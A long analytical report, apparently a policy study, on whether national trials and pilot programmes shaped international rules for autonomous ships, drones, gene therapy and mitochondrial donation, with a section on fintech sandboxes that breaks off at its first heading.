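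The shortage of operating experience was an issue in a dispute over whether remote operation centres, the control rooms on shore, count as part of a ship's bridge. The STCW watchkeeping rules are written for officers on the bridge, so they can cover a centre's staff if the centre counts as part of it. One delegation objected that there was too little experience of how these centres perform to decide, and asked the committee to wait for results from ships in service. The working group kept the existing text, which lets each country's administration treat a centre as part of the bridge if it chooses.

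Trials could have helped to set numerical limits, because even a short one can measure how quickly remote operators notice an alarm and understand what is happening. The Code instead requires that operators have "ample time" to understand the situation before they take over. Its chapter on communications requires a connection good enough for safe operation but sets no maximum delay. The Code also lists examples of limits that a ship's designers might set, including no more than "X" ships within six nautical miles.

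Because the Code leaves numbers to national administrations, it can be written with much less evidence from trials, and finished before any results exist. The omission is deliberate, since ships differ and a delay fixed in seconds might be out of date in three years. A goal-based code can still contain lessons from trials that are not visible in its text, because people learn which functions matter by trying to automate them.

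Existing treaties are a more obvious source than the trials for much of the Code's text. In the chapters on structure, fire and machinery, for example, the Code first requires an autonomous ship to meet the SOLAS rules, then adds requirements that are needed because there is no crew.

### Seafarers' objections

Seafarers' unions object that automation threatens jobs and that an uncrewed ship has nobody aboard to put out fires or repair engines. In 2019 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), which represents many of these unions, submitted a paper to the IMO on the treaty review, and the shipmasters' federation advised its delegates to support it. The ITF later volunteered to help draft the chapter on communications.

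Trial results do not resolve the objection about jobs, and successful trials make it more pressing. In May 2026 the Cook Islands raised a similar objection in the committee. Its delegation was concerned that the draft gave too little consideration to people, and asked how the IMO would ensure a fair move to other work for the many seafarers affected, particularly those from developing countries.

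Trials could answer the objection about safety, but so far they mostly have not. Japan's first demonstrations had seafarers on board, as did the *Yara Birkeland* when it entered service. Such trials can show that software steers well under supervision, but not what happens when a fire starts on a ship with no crew or when an uncrewed ship has to rescue people from the water. The Code nevertheless covers both cases. For example, it requires rescue equipment that people in the water can use safely without help from a crew.

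The Code partly addresses the unions' concerns. Every ship must have a human master who is responsible for it, and the master must be on board if anyone else is. Remote operators must have qualifications at least equal to those the STCW convention requires. The last provision protects the value of seafarers' training, though it does not specify how many of them will have work.

### The experience-building phase

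The IMO plans to make up for the shortage of evidence through an experience-building phase, in which governments apply the voluntary Code and report what happens before the committee adopts a binding version. Hiroyuki Yamada described a draft plan for this phase, which aims to review and improve the text systematically using experience from the design and operation of real ships. The work has three overlapping streams: collecting data, analysing it, and revising the Code. Administrations would use a draft template to report on the design, approval and operation of their ships and to comment on particular provisions.

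The committee has agreed only part of this. In May 2026 it set up the phase and endorsed a road map that contains the three streams and their dates. But its report records that the working group had no time to discuss the detailed framework, and the committee invited proposals for the next session. According to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), that session runs from 14 to 18 December 2026, so in early December the committee had still decided nothing about what governments should report. The current schedule is:

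| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Working group develops the framework, the reporting template and specifications for a shared data store |
| 2027 | The phase begins |
| 2028 | The committee starts drafting the binding code |
| By 1 July 2030 | The committee adopts the binding code and a new SOLAS chapter |
| 1 January 2032 | The binding code takes effect |

South Korea proposed a model with three stages similar to those the IMO used for its ballast water treaty. Japan proposed a standard form with three categories of feedback. One Sea, an industry alliance for autonomous shipping, also asked for standard data, along with strict deadlines and a record of barriers to the technology.

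If the plan works, it will produce the documents that the earlier trials did not. Administrations would submit results in a common format, analysts would report on them, and the drafters would have those reports when they wrote the binding text. Someone could then compare the voluntary Code with the binding one and look up the reason for each change. The committee has already postponed some questions for this purpose, including a Saudi proposal on how people and automated systems interact, and guidance on training crews.

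The Code also contains its own small pilot regime. A ship can receive a provisional certificate for testing, limited to a stated period and area, once its administration has approved a test plan. Simulation may form part of the testing but should not replace full-scale tests. Before adoption, some delegations were still unsure whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue these certificates, a choice that affects who would hold the results.

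The schedule is the main weakness. Drafting is due to begin about a year after the phase starts, so the first version of the binding code will rest on very little data. Several delegations called the 2032 date unrealistic and suggested 2036. The committee kept its 2030 target for adoption but accepted that it might have to reconsider. Such targets do slip at the IMO. Its environment committee ended its session on 4 December 2026 without adopting long-delayed carbon rules, as Gao reported in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026).

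Even if the data arrive on time, they will come from a small fleet. If 20 ships each made 300 voyages a year for three years without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as one in 6,000 voyages. To get more ships into the phase, the committee has invited governments to apply the Code to vessels under 500 gross tonnage, which SOLAS generally exempts. But data from small vessels in coastal waters may not show how a large ship behaves on the open sea.

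The administrations that approved the ships would also write the reports, and many of them would be in countries that want to sell the technology. Many developing countries have few such ships and few specialists to assess them, so they would contribute little data. For the reports to persuade other governments, the template would have to cover failures as well as successful voyages, in enough detail for others to check. Even then, a government could leave the failures out unless the committee makes reporting a condition of using the Code.

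## Did national drone programmes shape international aviation rules?

National drone regulations clearly shaped the international ones, but there is little evidence that the results of national drone programmes did. ICAO, the UN agency for aviation, compiled its voluntary rules for small drones from the regulations of five countries, and nothing suggests that it also used their flight or accident data. Practical experience had a more direct effect on SORA, a method for assessing the risk of drone flights. A group of national aviation authorities wrote it and revised it after several years of use.

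### ICAO's two sets of drone rules

Part IV of Annex 6 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, contains binding ICAO standards for remotely piloted aircraft on international flights. An expert panel drafted them, ICAO's Council adopted them in 2024, and they have applied since 26 November 2026. Operators now need a certificate much like an airline's. ICAO had already agreed on rules for licensing remote pilots and certifying their aircraft as airworthy.

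All three requirements come from the system for crewed aircraft, so the panel could write them without a trial. National programmes, by contrast, mostly tested small drones on domestic flights under exemptions. When ICAO announced the standards, it did not mention results from any national programme.

The voluntary set, the Model UAS Regulations of June 2020, is a template for national law on these smaller drones. (A UAS, or unmanned aircraft system, is a drone and the equipment that controls it.) Member states had asked ICAO for a framework for drones that, unlike airliners, do not fly internationally under instrument flight rules.

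### Rules from five countries

ICAO (2020) describes its model regulations as a compilation of rules then in force in Vanuatu, New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United States. Under the model regulations, a drone of up to 25 kilograms can fly without a special review if it stays within the pilot's sight, below 120 metres and in daylight. It must also stay at least 30 metres from uninvolved people, at least 4 kilometres from an airport with a control tower, and away from populated areas. Most of these figures are in square brackets, which mark where a national authority may insert its own.

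National drone rules influenced the text of ICAO's model drone regulations. New Zealand's rules and the ICAO model both have Parts numbered 101 and 102, and both define a "shielded operation", a flight close to an object and below its top, in the same words. ICAO also offers a Canadian circular on safety standards for manufacturers as a companion document.

The copied limits may reflect some evidence if the first country to adopt them had tested them. But the model regulations give no reason for their 30-metre distance, so a government that adopts it cannot tell whether it came from crash tests or an older rule.

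According to ICAO, its staff looked for common features and best practices in many states' regulations. ICAO also asks states to send their drone regulations and any later replacements, but not flight hours or accident records. Under ICAO's model regulations, a pilot whose drone seriously injures someone reports the injury to the national authority.

The list refers to Vanuatu's regulations, so Vanuatu's inclusion doesn't show that its well-known vaccine trial influenced ICAO. A country can have drone regulations without having run a trial.

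### Medical deliveries in Rwanda and Vanuatu

Rwanda has one of the longest-running national drone programmes. Since 2016 the American company Zipline has flown blood and other medical supplies to hospitals there, using small fixed-wing drones that drop packages by parachute. In 2022 researchers reported in *The Lancet Global Health* on 12,733 orders for blood products between 2017 and 2019. Drone deliveries took about 50 minutes on average, at least 79 minutes less than by road. After a year, hospitals let about two thirds less blood expire.

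Vanuatu's trial was much smaller. In December 2018 the government and UNICEF had the Australian company Swoop Aero fly vaccines almost 40 kilometres across the island of Erromango. A nurse then vaccinated 13 children and five pregnant women.

These are good results for a health ministry, but an aviation committee needs different data, such as how often operators lost control of a drone and how many people were underneath. Erromango also has few inhabitants, so results from there would be a poor guide to flights over a city.

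The companies' employees may still have shared what they learned with international drafters. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) lists employees of both Zipline and Swoop among SORA's contributors.

### The American programmes

The United States ran a larger programme with a regulatory purpose. In 2018 its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) picked ten applicants for drone exemptions, all of them state, local or tribal governments working with companies. Nine took part in the Integration Pilot Program, in 36 operating environments, according to the FAA's *IPP Final Report* (2021). They tested flights over people, flights beyond the pilot's sight, package delivery and equipment for avoiding other aircraft.

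The programme seems to have influenced American rules. It directly informed the 2021 rule on flights over people, according to *How new FAA program plans to tackle increased drone integration*, an article on an aircraft club's website. But that rule came too late for ICAO's model regulations of June 2020, which drew on the American rules then in force. The FAA's final report on the programme also came too late, in July 2021.

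The day after the programme ended in October 2020, the FAA started a follow-up called BEYOND, with eight lead participants. According to FAA's *BEYOND*, one aim is to collect data for performance-based standards, which set the result an operator must achieve but not the method. Participants send in monthly flight reports and details of abnormal events. But FAA's *2120-0800 UAS_Integration-Supporting Statement A*, a supporting statement for this data collection, describes the extra submissions as "not statistical in nature". They could show what kinds of failure occur, but they would be a poor basis for an accident rate that another country could use.

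In June 2025 the US transport department's inspector general published an audit of the BEYOND programme. The FAA's approvals for flights beyond the pilot's sight rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023 (DroneLife, 2025), though this does not show how safe the flights were. BEYOND's participants met one of their six operational targets. Another target was eight flights in one month, and more in later months, without an observer watching the sky. Three of the eight participants partly met it.

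The auditors' recommendations suggest that the FAA had trouble using the data even within the United States. They include putting all the flight data in one searchable place, checking its accuracy and explaining to participants how the FAA uses it to inform policy, according to Mary Scott Nabers' *FAA plots course to integrate advanced drone technology into air network*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had separately told the FAA to set up a formal process for learning lessons from its drone work. In January 2024 the FAA replied that it was developing one, according to GAO's *Drones*.

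Foreign regulators were unlikely to learn much from the data if participants did not know how their own regulator used it. By February 2026, more than eight years after the first programme began, American operators still needed a waiver or exemption to fly beyond the pilot's sight, according to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026).

### How an operator scores a flight with SORA

Operators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for drone flights that are too risky for the general rules on small drones but do not need the full certification of an airliner. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of national aviation authorities, wrote SORA. JARUS had 73 members in 2025, according to Unmanned Airspace's *JARUS votes in new Chair and Vice-Chair for Americas* (2025). SORA counts as an international agreement here, although it binds nobody until a regulator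 adopts it.

In version 2.5, an operator works through ten steps. The example is a drone 2 metres across, with a top speed of 30 metres a second, carrying medicine over a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre.

| Step | What the operator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describes the aircraft, the route and the area | The medicine flight, beyond the pilot's sight |
| 2 | Scores the risk to people on the ground, from the drone's size and speed and the population below | 6 |
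| 3 | Subtracts points for protective measures | One point because the drone could not break through a roof and one for a parachute, which leaves 4 |
| 4 | Classes the risk of meeting a crewed aircraft, from a (very low) to d (high) | c |
| 5 | Lowers that class, where possible, by limiting where and when the drone flies | Quiet hours only, which gives b |
| 6 | Shows how the drone will avoid other aircraft in flight | Equipment that detects them, and a rapid descent |
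| 7 | Combines the ground score and the air class into a level from I to VI | III |
| 8 | Works out how reliably the drone must stay inside its area, given who is nearby | Checks the population within 5.4 kilometres, or three minutes' flight |
| 9 | Meets up to 17 safety objectives, with stronger proof at higher levels | Maintenance, crew training and others |
| 10 | Gives the regulator all the evidence | The finished file |

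Without the parachute, the ground score would be 5 and the level would be IV. At that level in the European Union, the drone's designer would need a verification report from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Declarations are mostly enough for design requirements up to level III.

The scores are meant to keep deaths on the ground below one per million flight hours, a target JARUS chose to match crewed aviation. In simplified form, the expected number of deaths per hour is the rate at which operators lose control, multiplied by the area a crash would affect and the population density there. In the example suburb, an area of 100 square metres contains 0.2 people on average, so if a crash affects that much space, the operator could lose control once every 200,000 hours and still meet the target, even before counting the protection from roofs and parachutes.

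The formula shows which measurements from a trial would be useful. To show directly that it meets the target, a country would need about 3 million flight hours without a death, by the same rule as for a clean accident record. A hundred drones flying eight hours a day would take ten years to fly that many. Showing that operators lose control less than once in 200,000 hours would take 600,000 hours without such a loss, or about two years with the same fleet. Engineers could also measure the area a crash affects by dropping drones on a test range.

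### From version 2.0 to version 2.5

Lorenzo Murzilli of Switzerland's Federal Office of Civil Aviation led JARUS's working group on SORA from the first drafts in 2016. The group published version 2.0 in January 2019. In *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA)* (2019), JARUS promised that feedback from real operations would "form the backbone" of later revisions. EASA accepted the method in October 2019 as a way for operators to comply with EU drone law, and Australia and Canada also recognised it.

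Authorisations under SORA resemble small pilot regimes, but they are a permanent part of the law, so they continue to provide experience after a trial would have ended.

JARUS released version 2.5 in May 2024. Britain began using its own version in April 2025, and EASA adopted a European one that September. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) explains that the change was made because, after nearly four years of use, operators and national authorities had found ambiguities to resolve and procedures to simplify. The legal decision itself, EASA's *Executive Director Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), states that JARUS developed the new version on the basis of this feedback.

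Specific changes are better documented for drones than for the shipping code. One example is the containment rule, which sets how reliably a drone must stay inside its area. SORA 2.0 was stricter than necessary in some cases, and SORA 2.5 eased the requirement. EASA justified the change by saying it would reduce the burden on operators, and cited no accident records. According to Unmanned Airspace's *JARUS meeting “gives green light to SORA 2.5*, Jörg Dittrich, who took over the working group in December 2022, said the revision corrected "exaggerations and inaccuracies in certain use cases".

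The dates weaken the case that experience drove the most important numbers. JARUS sent the first draft of version 2.5 to its members in October 2021, only two years after EASA had accepted version 2.0. That draft already contained the new ground-risk table, whose scores JARUS had updated using a mathematical model. Later drafts changed the containment rules and the structure, and clarified the text.

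Operators also did not get everything they wanted from the new scores. In *A Parametric Comparison of JARUS SORA 2.0 and 2.5 Ground Risk Models*, del Estal Herrero, Apter and Hristozov (2025) found that initial ground-risk scores tend to be higher under version 2.5, by up to three points for some flights within the pilot's sight. Operators can offset some of the increase with new protective measures. All three researchers worked for drone companies and had helped JARUS with version 2.5, and they constructed their examples instead of using real flights. They warned that some existing businesses might struggle under the new version and asked regulators to keep accepting the old one for a few years. EASA recommended six months, and Switzerland stopped taking new applications under version 2.0 in April 2026.

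Companies had a large part in the drafting. An official of the Swiss aviation office and an employee of Wing, a drone delivery company, jointly led the task force on the main text. Some contributors moved between regulators and companies between the two versions. Alexandra Florin was at EASA in 2019 and at Wing by 2024, while Peter Sachs moved from Airbus to the FAA. The contributors' practical knowledge makes their advice valuable, but the companies involved also gain from easier approvals. People who live under the flight paths had no comparable role.

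When EASA consulted on its own version, it received 855 comments. Some suggested further improvements to the method, but most commenters wanted Europe to stay close to the JARUS text, partly so that products and services could transfer between countries. EASA therefore left the improvements for JARUS to discuss in version 3.0. Once countries share a text, a regulator with new evidence has a reason to wait for the next joint revision instead of acting alone.

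### The four tests applied

SORA is also separate from ICAO's rules, so a change to SORA does not automatically change an ICAO standard. Australia's regulator, CASA, describes JARUS's specifications as below ICAO's remit, and ICAO first invited JARUS to its Assembly in 2025.

| Rule | Came first? | Results submitted? | Used by the drafters? | Provision changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO's binding standards, 2024 | Yes, in Rwanda, Vanuatu and the first American programme | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
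| ICAO's model regulations, 2020 | Yes in Rwanda and Vanuatu, while the American programme was still running | Not shown, though ICAO collected national regulations | Not shown for results, but ICAO used the regulations | Only through copied text |
| SORA version 2.5, 2024 | Yes, as use of version 2.0 | Yes, mostly as comments on the method | Yes | Yes for wording, probably for containment, not shown for the ground-risk scores |

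It is unclear whether Rwanda, Vanuatu or the United States submitted papers to ICAO with results from their drone programmes. If they did, the results could have influenced the binding standards without ICAO mentioning them in its announcements.

SORA is the clearest case so far of practice changing an international rule. The feedback was mainly that the text was hard to apply, a problem that operators notice at once and regulators can fix by rewriting a paragraph. Evidence on how often drones fall takes much longer to collect, and few operators have a reason to volunteer it.

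EASA now plans to collect usage and safety incident data from operators. If it shares the data with JARUS before version 3.0 is final, the drafters could compare the model's assumptions with what happened in Europe, much as the IMO hopes to do for ships in its experience-building phase. In May 2025, JARUS was aiming to have version 3.0 ready for a decision within 12 to 15 months, "if possible", according to Unmanned Airspace's *JARUS plenary session discusses SORA 3.0 and regulation harmonisation*. By then, the new European rules would have had a very short safety record, since they took effect only in autumn 2025.

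## Did national decisions on gene therapy shape international rules?

Gene therapy treats disease by adding or altering genetic material. Doctors usually treat the patient's own cells, either inside the body, such as in the liver or eye, or by removing blood cells, changing them in a laboratory and returning them. Patients do not pass these changes on to their children. Doctors can also change the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, and a child born from them may pass the change on to later generations.

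International rules on gene therapy and on heritable genetic changes have developed separately. Drug regulators agreed in 2023 on how to test where a gene therapy goes in the body, after many years of national trials and approvals. A 1997 European treaty forbids heritable changes, and Britain's experience with a related technique has not altered it.

### How drug regulators agree on guidelines

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes common guidelines on how companies should test medicines. Regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States founded it in 1990, and regulators from countries such as China, Brazil and South Korea have since joined. Without common guidelines, a company may have to repeat the same animal tests for each country.

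The ICH follows much the same steps as the UN agencies for shipping and aviation. Experts from regulators and drug companies draft its guidelines together, and only the regulators adopt them. The guidelines are standards, not treaties, and FDA's *S12 Nonclinical Biodistribution Considerations for Gene Therapy Products* (2023), the American edition of the gene therapy guideline, is explicitly non-binding. But a company that departs from a guideline has to convince the regulator that its own method is as good.

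### Guideline S12

A gene therapy needs a carrier, called a vector, to get genetic material into cells. Many therapies use adeno-associated virus (AAV), which is harmless. After an injection, some of the vector reaches organs that the doctors did not intend to treat, where it could cause damage. If it reached the ovaries or testes, it might change DNA that the patient's children inherit. Companies therefore give the therapy to animals and measure how much of its genetic material is in each organ over time. Guideline S12 covers these tests, which regulators call biodistribution studies.

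The European Medicines Agency's *ICH S12 Guideline on nonclinical biodistribution considerations for gene therapy products* (2023) gives a common definition of biodistribution and recommends that companies finish biodistribution studies before the first human trial. Companies should test a dose at least as high as the highest planned for patients, and sample at least eleven tissues and fluids, including the liver, brain, heart, blood, and ovaries or testes. The guideline generally recommends at least five rodents or three larger animals of each sex for each dose group and sampling time.

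Groups this small can show where a vector usually goes but reveal little about unusual cases. If none of three male monkeys has the vector in his testes, the 95% upper bound on the share of monkeys that would have it there is still 63%.

S12 also lets companies avoid some animal studies. A company may be able to rely on results from an earlier product that used the same vector to carry a different gene, because the vector largely determines where a therapy goes in the body. The company has to justify this, and a different dose or route of administration can rule it out.

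By December 2023 the United States, the European Union, Canada, Japan, China and Switzerland had put S12 into effect, according to a list reproduced in *FOI 23/984* (2024), a reply by Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, to an information request. Britain intended to follow but had not set a date.

### What the drafters drew on

S12 mentions no approved products or trials, and its three references are all to other ICH documents. The case that national experience shaped it therefore depends on how it was developed and who wrote it.

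The idea dates from at least February 2014, when an American conference on gene therapy identified biodistribution as a subject where existing animal data and clinical trial experience could support a common worldwide approach. In May 2015 regulators from the United States, Europe, Japan, Canada and several other places compared their requirements in public. *Biodistribution studies* (Huang, Havert and colleagues, 2016) reported that the regulators designed these studies case by case but broadly agreed on their purpose. The regulators also discussed how to avoid repeating studies of vectors in the same class.

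The regulators' joint working group then wrote an eight-page reflection paper. According to *IPRP Details Expectations for Biodistribution Assessments for Gene Therapies* (Mezher, 2018), the paper covers when to do biodistribution studies, how to design them, how to measure the vector, and what should trigger further studies. S12 covers all of these and adds cells modified outside the body, which the reflection paper left out.

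Some of the same people worked on both efforts. Mercedes Serabian of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) co-wrote the 2016 report and was later the first regulatory chair of the S12 group, according to *ICH S12ガイドラインの概要* (Hirata, 2024), an overview in Japanese. Hirata, from Japan's drug agency, led the drafting of S12.

A 2022 survey by Schmidt, Giblin and colleagues, *Current global regulatory landscape for biodistribution & shedding assessment*, shows that national guidance had already covered many of the same topics.

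| Subject | Earlier national or EU guidance | S12 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Japan asked companies to explain why if they did no study before the first trial | Finish before the first trial |
| Species | An EU guideline asked for at least two, one of them not a rodent | A biologically relevant species, with no minimum of two |
| Dose | The same EU guideline also asked for an injection into a vein of at least ten times the patients' dose | At least the highest planned clinical dose, but no more than the highest dose in the toxicology study |
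| Tissues | The United States recommended a minimum list | A minimum list of eleven tissues and fluids |
| Earlier data | The United States accepted data from similar products on how long a vector persists | Data on the same vector may replace a new study |

The EU guideline in the table covered the risk of accidentally changing inherited DNA. S12 leaves the full assessment of that risk to other documents, so the comparison does not prove that European regulators gave up the stricter tests.

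S12 clearly passed through the text and expertise routes. Evidence probably mattered too, because companies seeking approval had to give each regulator data on where their product spread in the body. For example, the file for Luxturna, a treatment for an inherited form of blindness, included results from monkeys three months after an injection under the retina. Most of the vector was in the fluids of the treated eye, with traces in the optic nerve, liver and spleen and none in the ovaries or testes. Regulators who had read several such files would know which organs were worth checking, and could use that knowledge in the working group without citing any company's data.

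Moffit, Blanset and colleagues (2022) argue in *Regulatory Consideration for the Nonclinical Safety Assessment of Gene Therapies* that accumulated examples made biodistribution, the spread of a therapy through the body, mature enough to be the first gene therapy topic for harmonised animal testing. An earlier failure supports their argument. In 2009 the ICH began work on shedding, the release of a vector in urine, saliva and other body fluids, which could expose other people to it. Two years later it gave up on a common guideline, citing "the current state of the science and related resource allocation". The state of the evidence therefore seems to affect whether regulators write a common rule, although the ICH also cited resources.

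The national data were still hard to combine. When Schmidt and colleagues began to build a database of published AAV studies, they found that researchers used different units, sampled different tissues at different times and often left out details of their methods. S12 should make later studies easier to compare, and this effect may be greater than the influence the national data had on S12.

Moffit and colleagues want the ICH to go further. One of their proposals is that countries agree on how long to monitor patients for cancer, which a vector has a small risk of causing if it inserts itself into a patient's DNA. They argue that this monitoring should replace long animal studies because those studies cannot detect events this rare. All seven worked for drug companies, which would save money if regulators asked for fewer animal studies, but their statistical point is sound.

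### Japan's conditional approvals

Japan's system is much closer to a pilot regime. Since November 2014, the health ministry has been able to approve regenerative products, which include cell and gene therapies, for up to seven years on limited evidence. Under the legal criteria set out by PMDA, the country's drug agency, the product must vary from batch to batch, as living cells do. The ministry must also expect the product to work and must not expect its side effects to outweigh its benefit. To obtain full approval, the company must then use patient data to show that the product works.

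By March 2026 the ministry had approved at least eight products this way. The first four were HeartSheet, a patch of the patient's own muscle cells for severe heart failure; Stemirac, a stem-cell treatment for spinal cord injury; Collategene, a gene therapy for leg ulcers; and Delytact, a modified virus that attacks brain tumours. Akuugo, a treatment for brain injury, followed in 2024, and Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease, in 2025. The other two use reprogrammed stem cells. The Medicine Maker's *Japan clears first iPSC therapies for clinical use* describes early results for one of them, including better movement in several patients.

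Two of the first four products left the market in 2024. In June, the maker of Collategene stopped selling it in Japan and planned to apply again, Pharma Japan reported. In July, an expert panel refused HeartSheet full approval, and Terumo, its maker, decided to stop selling it. According to Citeline's *HeartSheet's Challenges And Withdrawal Hurt Japan's Cell Therapy Hopes*, Terumo had failed to show that the product worked and had only a limited number of patients to study.

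The scheme did what a trial should, since it produced an unwelcome result and the authorities acted on it, but HeartSheet had been on sale for almost nine years by then. Hakariya, Ozaki and colleagues (2025), in *Japan's Conditional/Time-Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine*, warn that under the scheme public health insurance risks paying for expensive treatments of unclear benefit. How companies collect the data is also a problem, because without a randomly chosen comparison group it is hard to tell whether patients who did well after treatment would have done well anyway.

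The clearest changes were in Japan. In March 2024, four months before the panel refused HeartSheet, the ministry issued guidance on how companies should plan their follow-up studies. The refusal cannot have caused this guidance, although officials may already have known that the data were poor. After the refusal, the council that advises on drug prices called for rethinking insurance coverage for such products. Headlines beside Pharma Japan's *Japan Panel Says No to Full Approval of HeartSheet* report stricter pricing rules in January 2026, starting with Elevidys.

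There is little sign that the results changed rules elsewhere. Taiwan passed a law in 2024 that also allows time-limited approval of regenerative products. Japan may have influenced it through the text route, but the similarity is weak evidence of that, and the European Union had offered conditional approval for medicines since 2006. The ICH has not written a guideline on how much evidence a regenerative product needs before early approval, and S12 does not address the question, even though Japan led the drafting. Takishima's *ICH S12ガイドラインについて*, another Japanese account by a member of the drafting team, attributes the guideline to a different problem, regulators' separate notices on biodistribution.

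Foreign regulators can learn from HeartSheet's failure how long a company may take to produce convincing data and how few patients it may have by then. They could take this into account when setting deadlines, without changing any published rule.

### Therapies made for one patient

Regulators now face products that cannot go through an ordinary trial with hundreds of patients, because only one person has the mutation being treated. In May 2025 doctors in Philadelphia reported treating a baby with a gene-editing therapy designed for him alone. A faulty letter of DNA caused his rare liver disease, and the therapy corrected that letter in some of his liver cells.

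In November 2025 two senior FDA officials proposed a "plausible mechanism pathway" for such therapies, and the agency followed with draft guidance in February 2026. Under this pathway, a company could combine results from several patients who each received a slightly different version of the same kind of therapy. If the therapies work as the biology predicts, the agency could approve the approach and ask for more data afterwards. As in Japan's scheme, companies would collect much of the evidence after approval, so its value depends on whether they keep following their patients.

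S12 already helps somewhat here. It covers gene-editing tools delivered without a virus, and a developer could use its reasoning to argue that therapies using the same carrier will go to the same organs. The American case did not influence S12, which the ICH adopted two years before the Philadelphia report.

The ICH has a discussion group on cell and gene therapies but no guideline on treatments for a single patient. In 2024 the FDA began a pilot called CoGenT Global, which shares evidence more directly by letting foreign regulators join the agency's internal reviews of gene therapies. They could then see results that a company had not published. This would matter most for one-patient therapies, because each country is likely to have only a few cases and could learn far more by seeing those from other countries too.

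### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce most of its energy, carry a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. Britain changed its law in 2015 to let doctors help women with such faults have healthy children of their own.

The Newcastle clinic uses pronuclear transfer. Embryologists fertilise the mother's egg and move its nuclear DNA into a donor's fertilised egg, which has healthy mitochondria and has had its own nuclear DNA removed. About 99.9% of the child's DNA comes from the parents and the rest from the donor.

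The law created a narrow pilot regime. The fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), has licensed only one clinic and decides each patient's case separately. By 1 July 2025 it had approved 35 patients (HFEA, 2025).

That month the clinic published its first detailed results in *Mitochondrial Donation in a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025). Twenty-two women had begun or completed the transfer, and eight children had been born, all healthy at birth. Other accounts give 19 or 25 women, apparently because they count from different stages of treatment. The children are four girls and four boys, including identical twins, and Newcastle Hospitals reported no sign of mitochondrial disease in any of them. Three of the eight had other health problems, according to the NHS's Genomics Education Programme.

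These results are encouraging, but the numbers are small. The eight births include identical twins from one embryo, so they count as seven independent cases. Even if all the children stay free of the disease, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 35%. Tests found little or none of the mother's faulty DNA in the children, but it can increase after birth. The Center for Genetics and Society's *UK Researchers Announce Eight Babies Born Through Three-Person IVF, but Questions Remain* cites reports of cases in which it did, sometimes overtaking the donor's. Experts quoted in AusSMC's *First babies born in the UK through mitochondrial donation* described the method as a way to reduce risk, not a perfect cure.

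Britain's law on mitochondrial donation influenced Australia before any clinical results were published. When Australia legalised the procedure in 2022, its parliament could draw on Britain's licensing system and on laboratory research, but not on evidence about the health of the children born in Newcastle after the treatment.

### The Oviedo Convention

The main international rule on heritable genetic changes is Article 13 of the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, signed in Oviedo, Spain, in 1997. The convention is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. It binds the 30 member states that have ratified it, which do not include Britain.

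Article 13 allows people to modify the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. It is debatable whether this covers mitochondrial donation. Before the law changed, the British government argued that the technique was not genetic modification, because it leaves the nuclear DNA unaltered. Critics reply that its purpose is to produce a child with different mitochondrial DNA, and the four Newcastle girls could pass theirs on to their children.

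Article 32 of the treaty provides for re-examination as science develops, and the Council of Europe's bioethics committee began to re-examine Article 13 in November 2020. The Council's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022) record that, after weighing the scientific developments and the ethical issues, the committee decided that the conditions for changing the article "were not met". It agreed instead to clarify, for example, that the article applies to research as well as treatment and that nobody may use modified eggs, sperm or embryos to have a child.

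The committee based the clarifications on experience of applying the treaty, which had left people unsure what some of its terms meant. Similar feedback led to clearer wording in SORA, the method for assessing drone flights. The clarifications do not show that results from a national trial had persuaded anyone. The Newcastle results came three years after the re-examination, so the 2022 decision does not show how the committee would have responded to them.

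### The WHO's framework

The World Health Organization (WHO) addressed heritable changes because of an experiment that no regulator had authorised. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The WHO appointed an expert committee the following month and published its governance framework in July 2021.

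The framework is voluntary guidance on the institutions and procedures a country needs to oversee gene editing in patients and embryos. The accompanying recommendations include registering trials and giving people a way to report illegal or unsafe work. The framework leaves each country to decide what to permit.

A single failure of oversight did more to start this work than years of licensed treatment in Britain. The failure provided evidence about enforcement, because it showed that a scientist could edit embryos and start a pregnancy before regulators found out. That evidence does little to settle whether a country that supervises clinics closely should allow heritable changes.

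### Why better results might not change the treaty

Supporters and opponents of heritable changes disagree partly about safety, and more Newcastle births would help to settle that. But opponents also object that the people affected cannot consent, or that allowing treatment would open the way to enhancing healthy children, and even a hundred healthy births would not answer those objections. By contrast, the regulators who wrote S12 already agreed that gene therapy was acceptable and that companies should check where it goes in the body, so they only had to agree on how companies should check.

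The safety question will take a long time to answer. Researchers will not know whether the Newcastle girls can pass on healthy mitochondria until the girls have children, probably in the 2040s or later.

Article 13 also limits the evidence available for its own revision. The 30 states that have ratified the treaty may not allow doctors to start a pregnancy with an embryo whose genome was changed in order to alter later generations, so they cannot run the trials that might show whether this is safe. The results would have to come from countries outside the treaty, and a government that regards those trials as wrong may refuse to rely on them, even if they were carefully recorded.

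## Did fintech sandboxes shape international financial standards?

Fintech companies use new technology to offer financial services such as payments, loans and investments. Since 2016, dozens of countries have let them test products in regulatory sandboxes. International bodies have meanwhile written standards for one part of fintech, crypto-assets. There is no sign that sandbox results influenced those standards. Changes between successive drafts show that the collapse of several large crypto businesses in 2022 did influence them.

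### The British sandbox step by step

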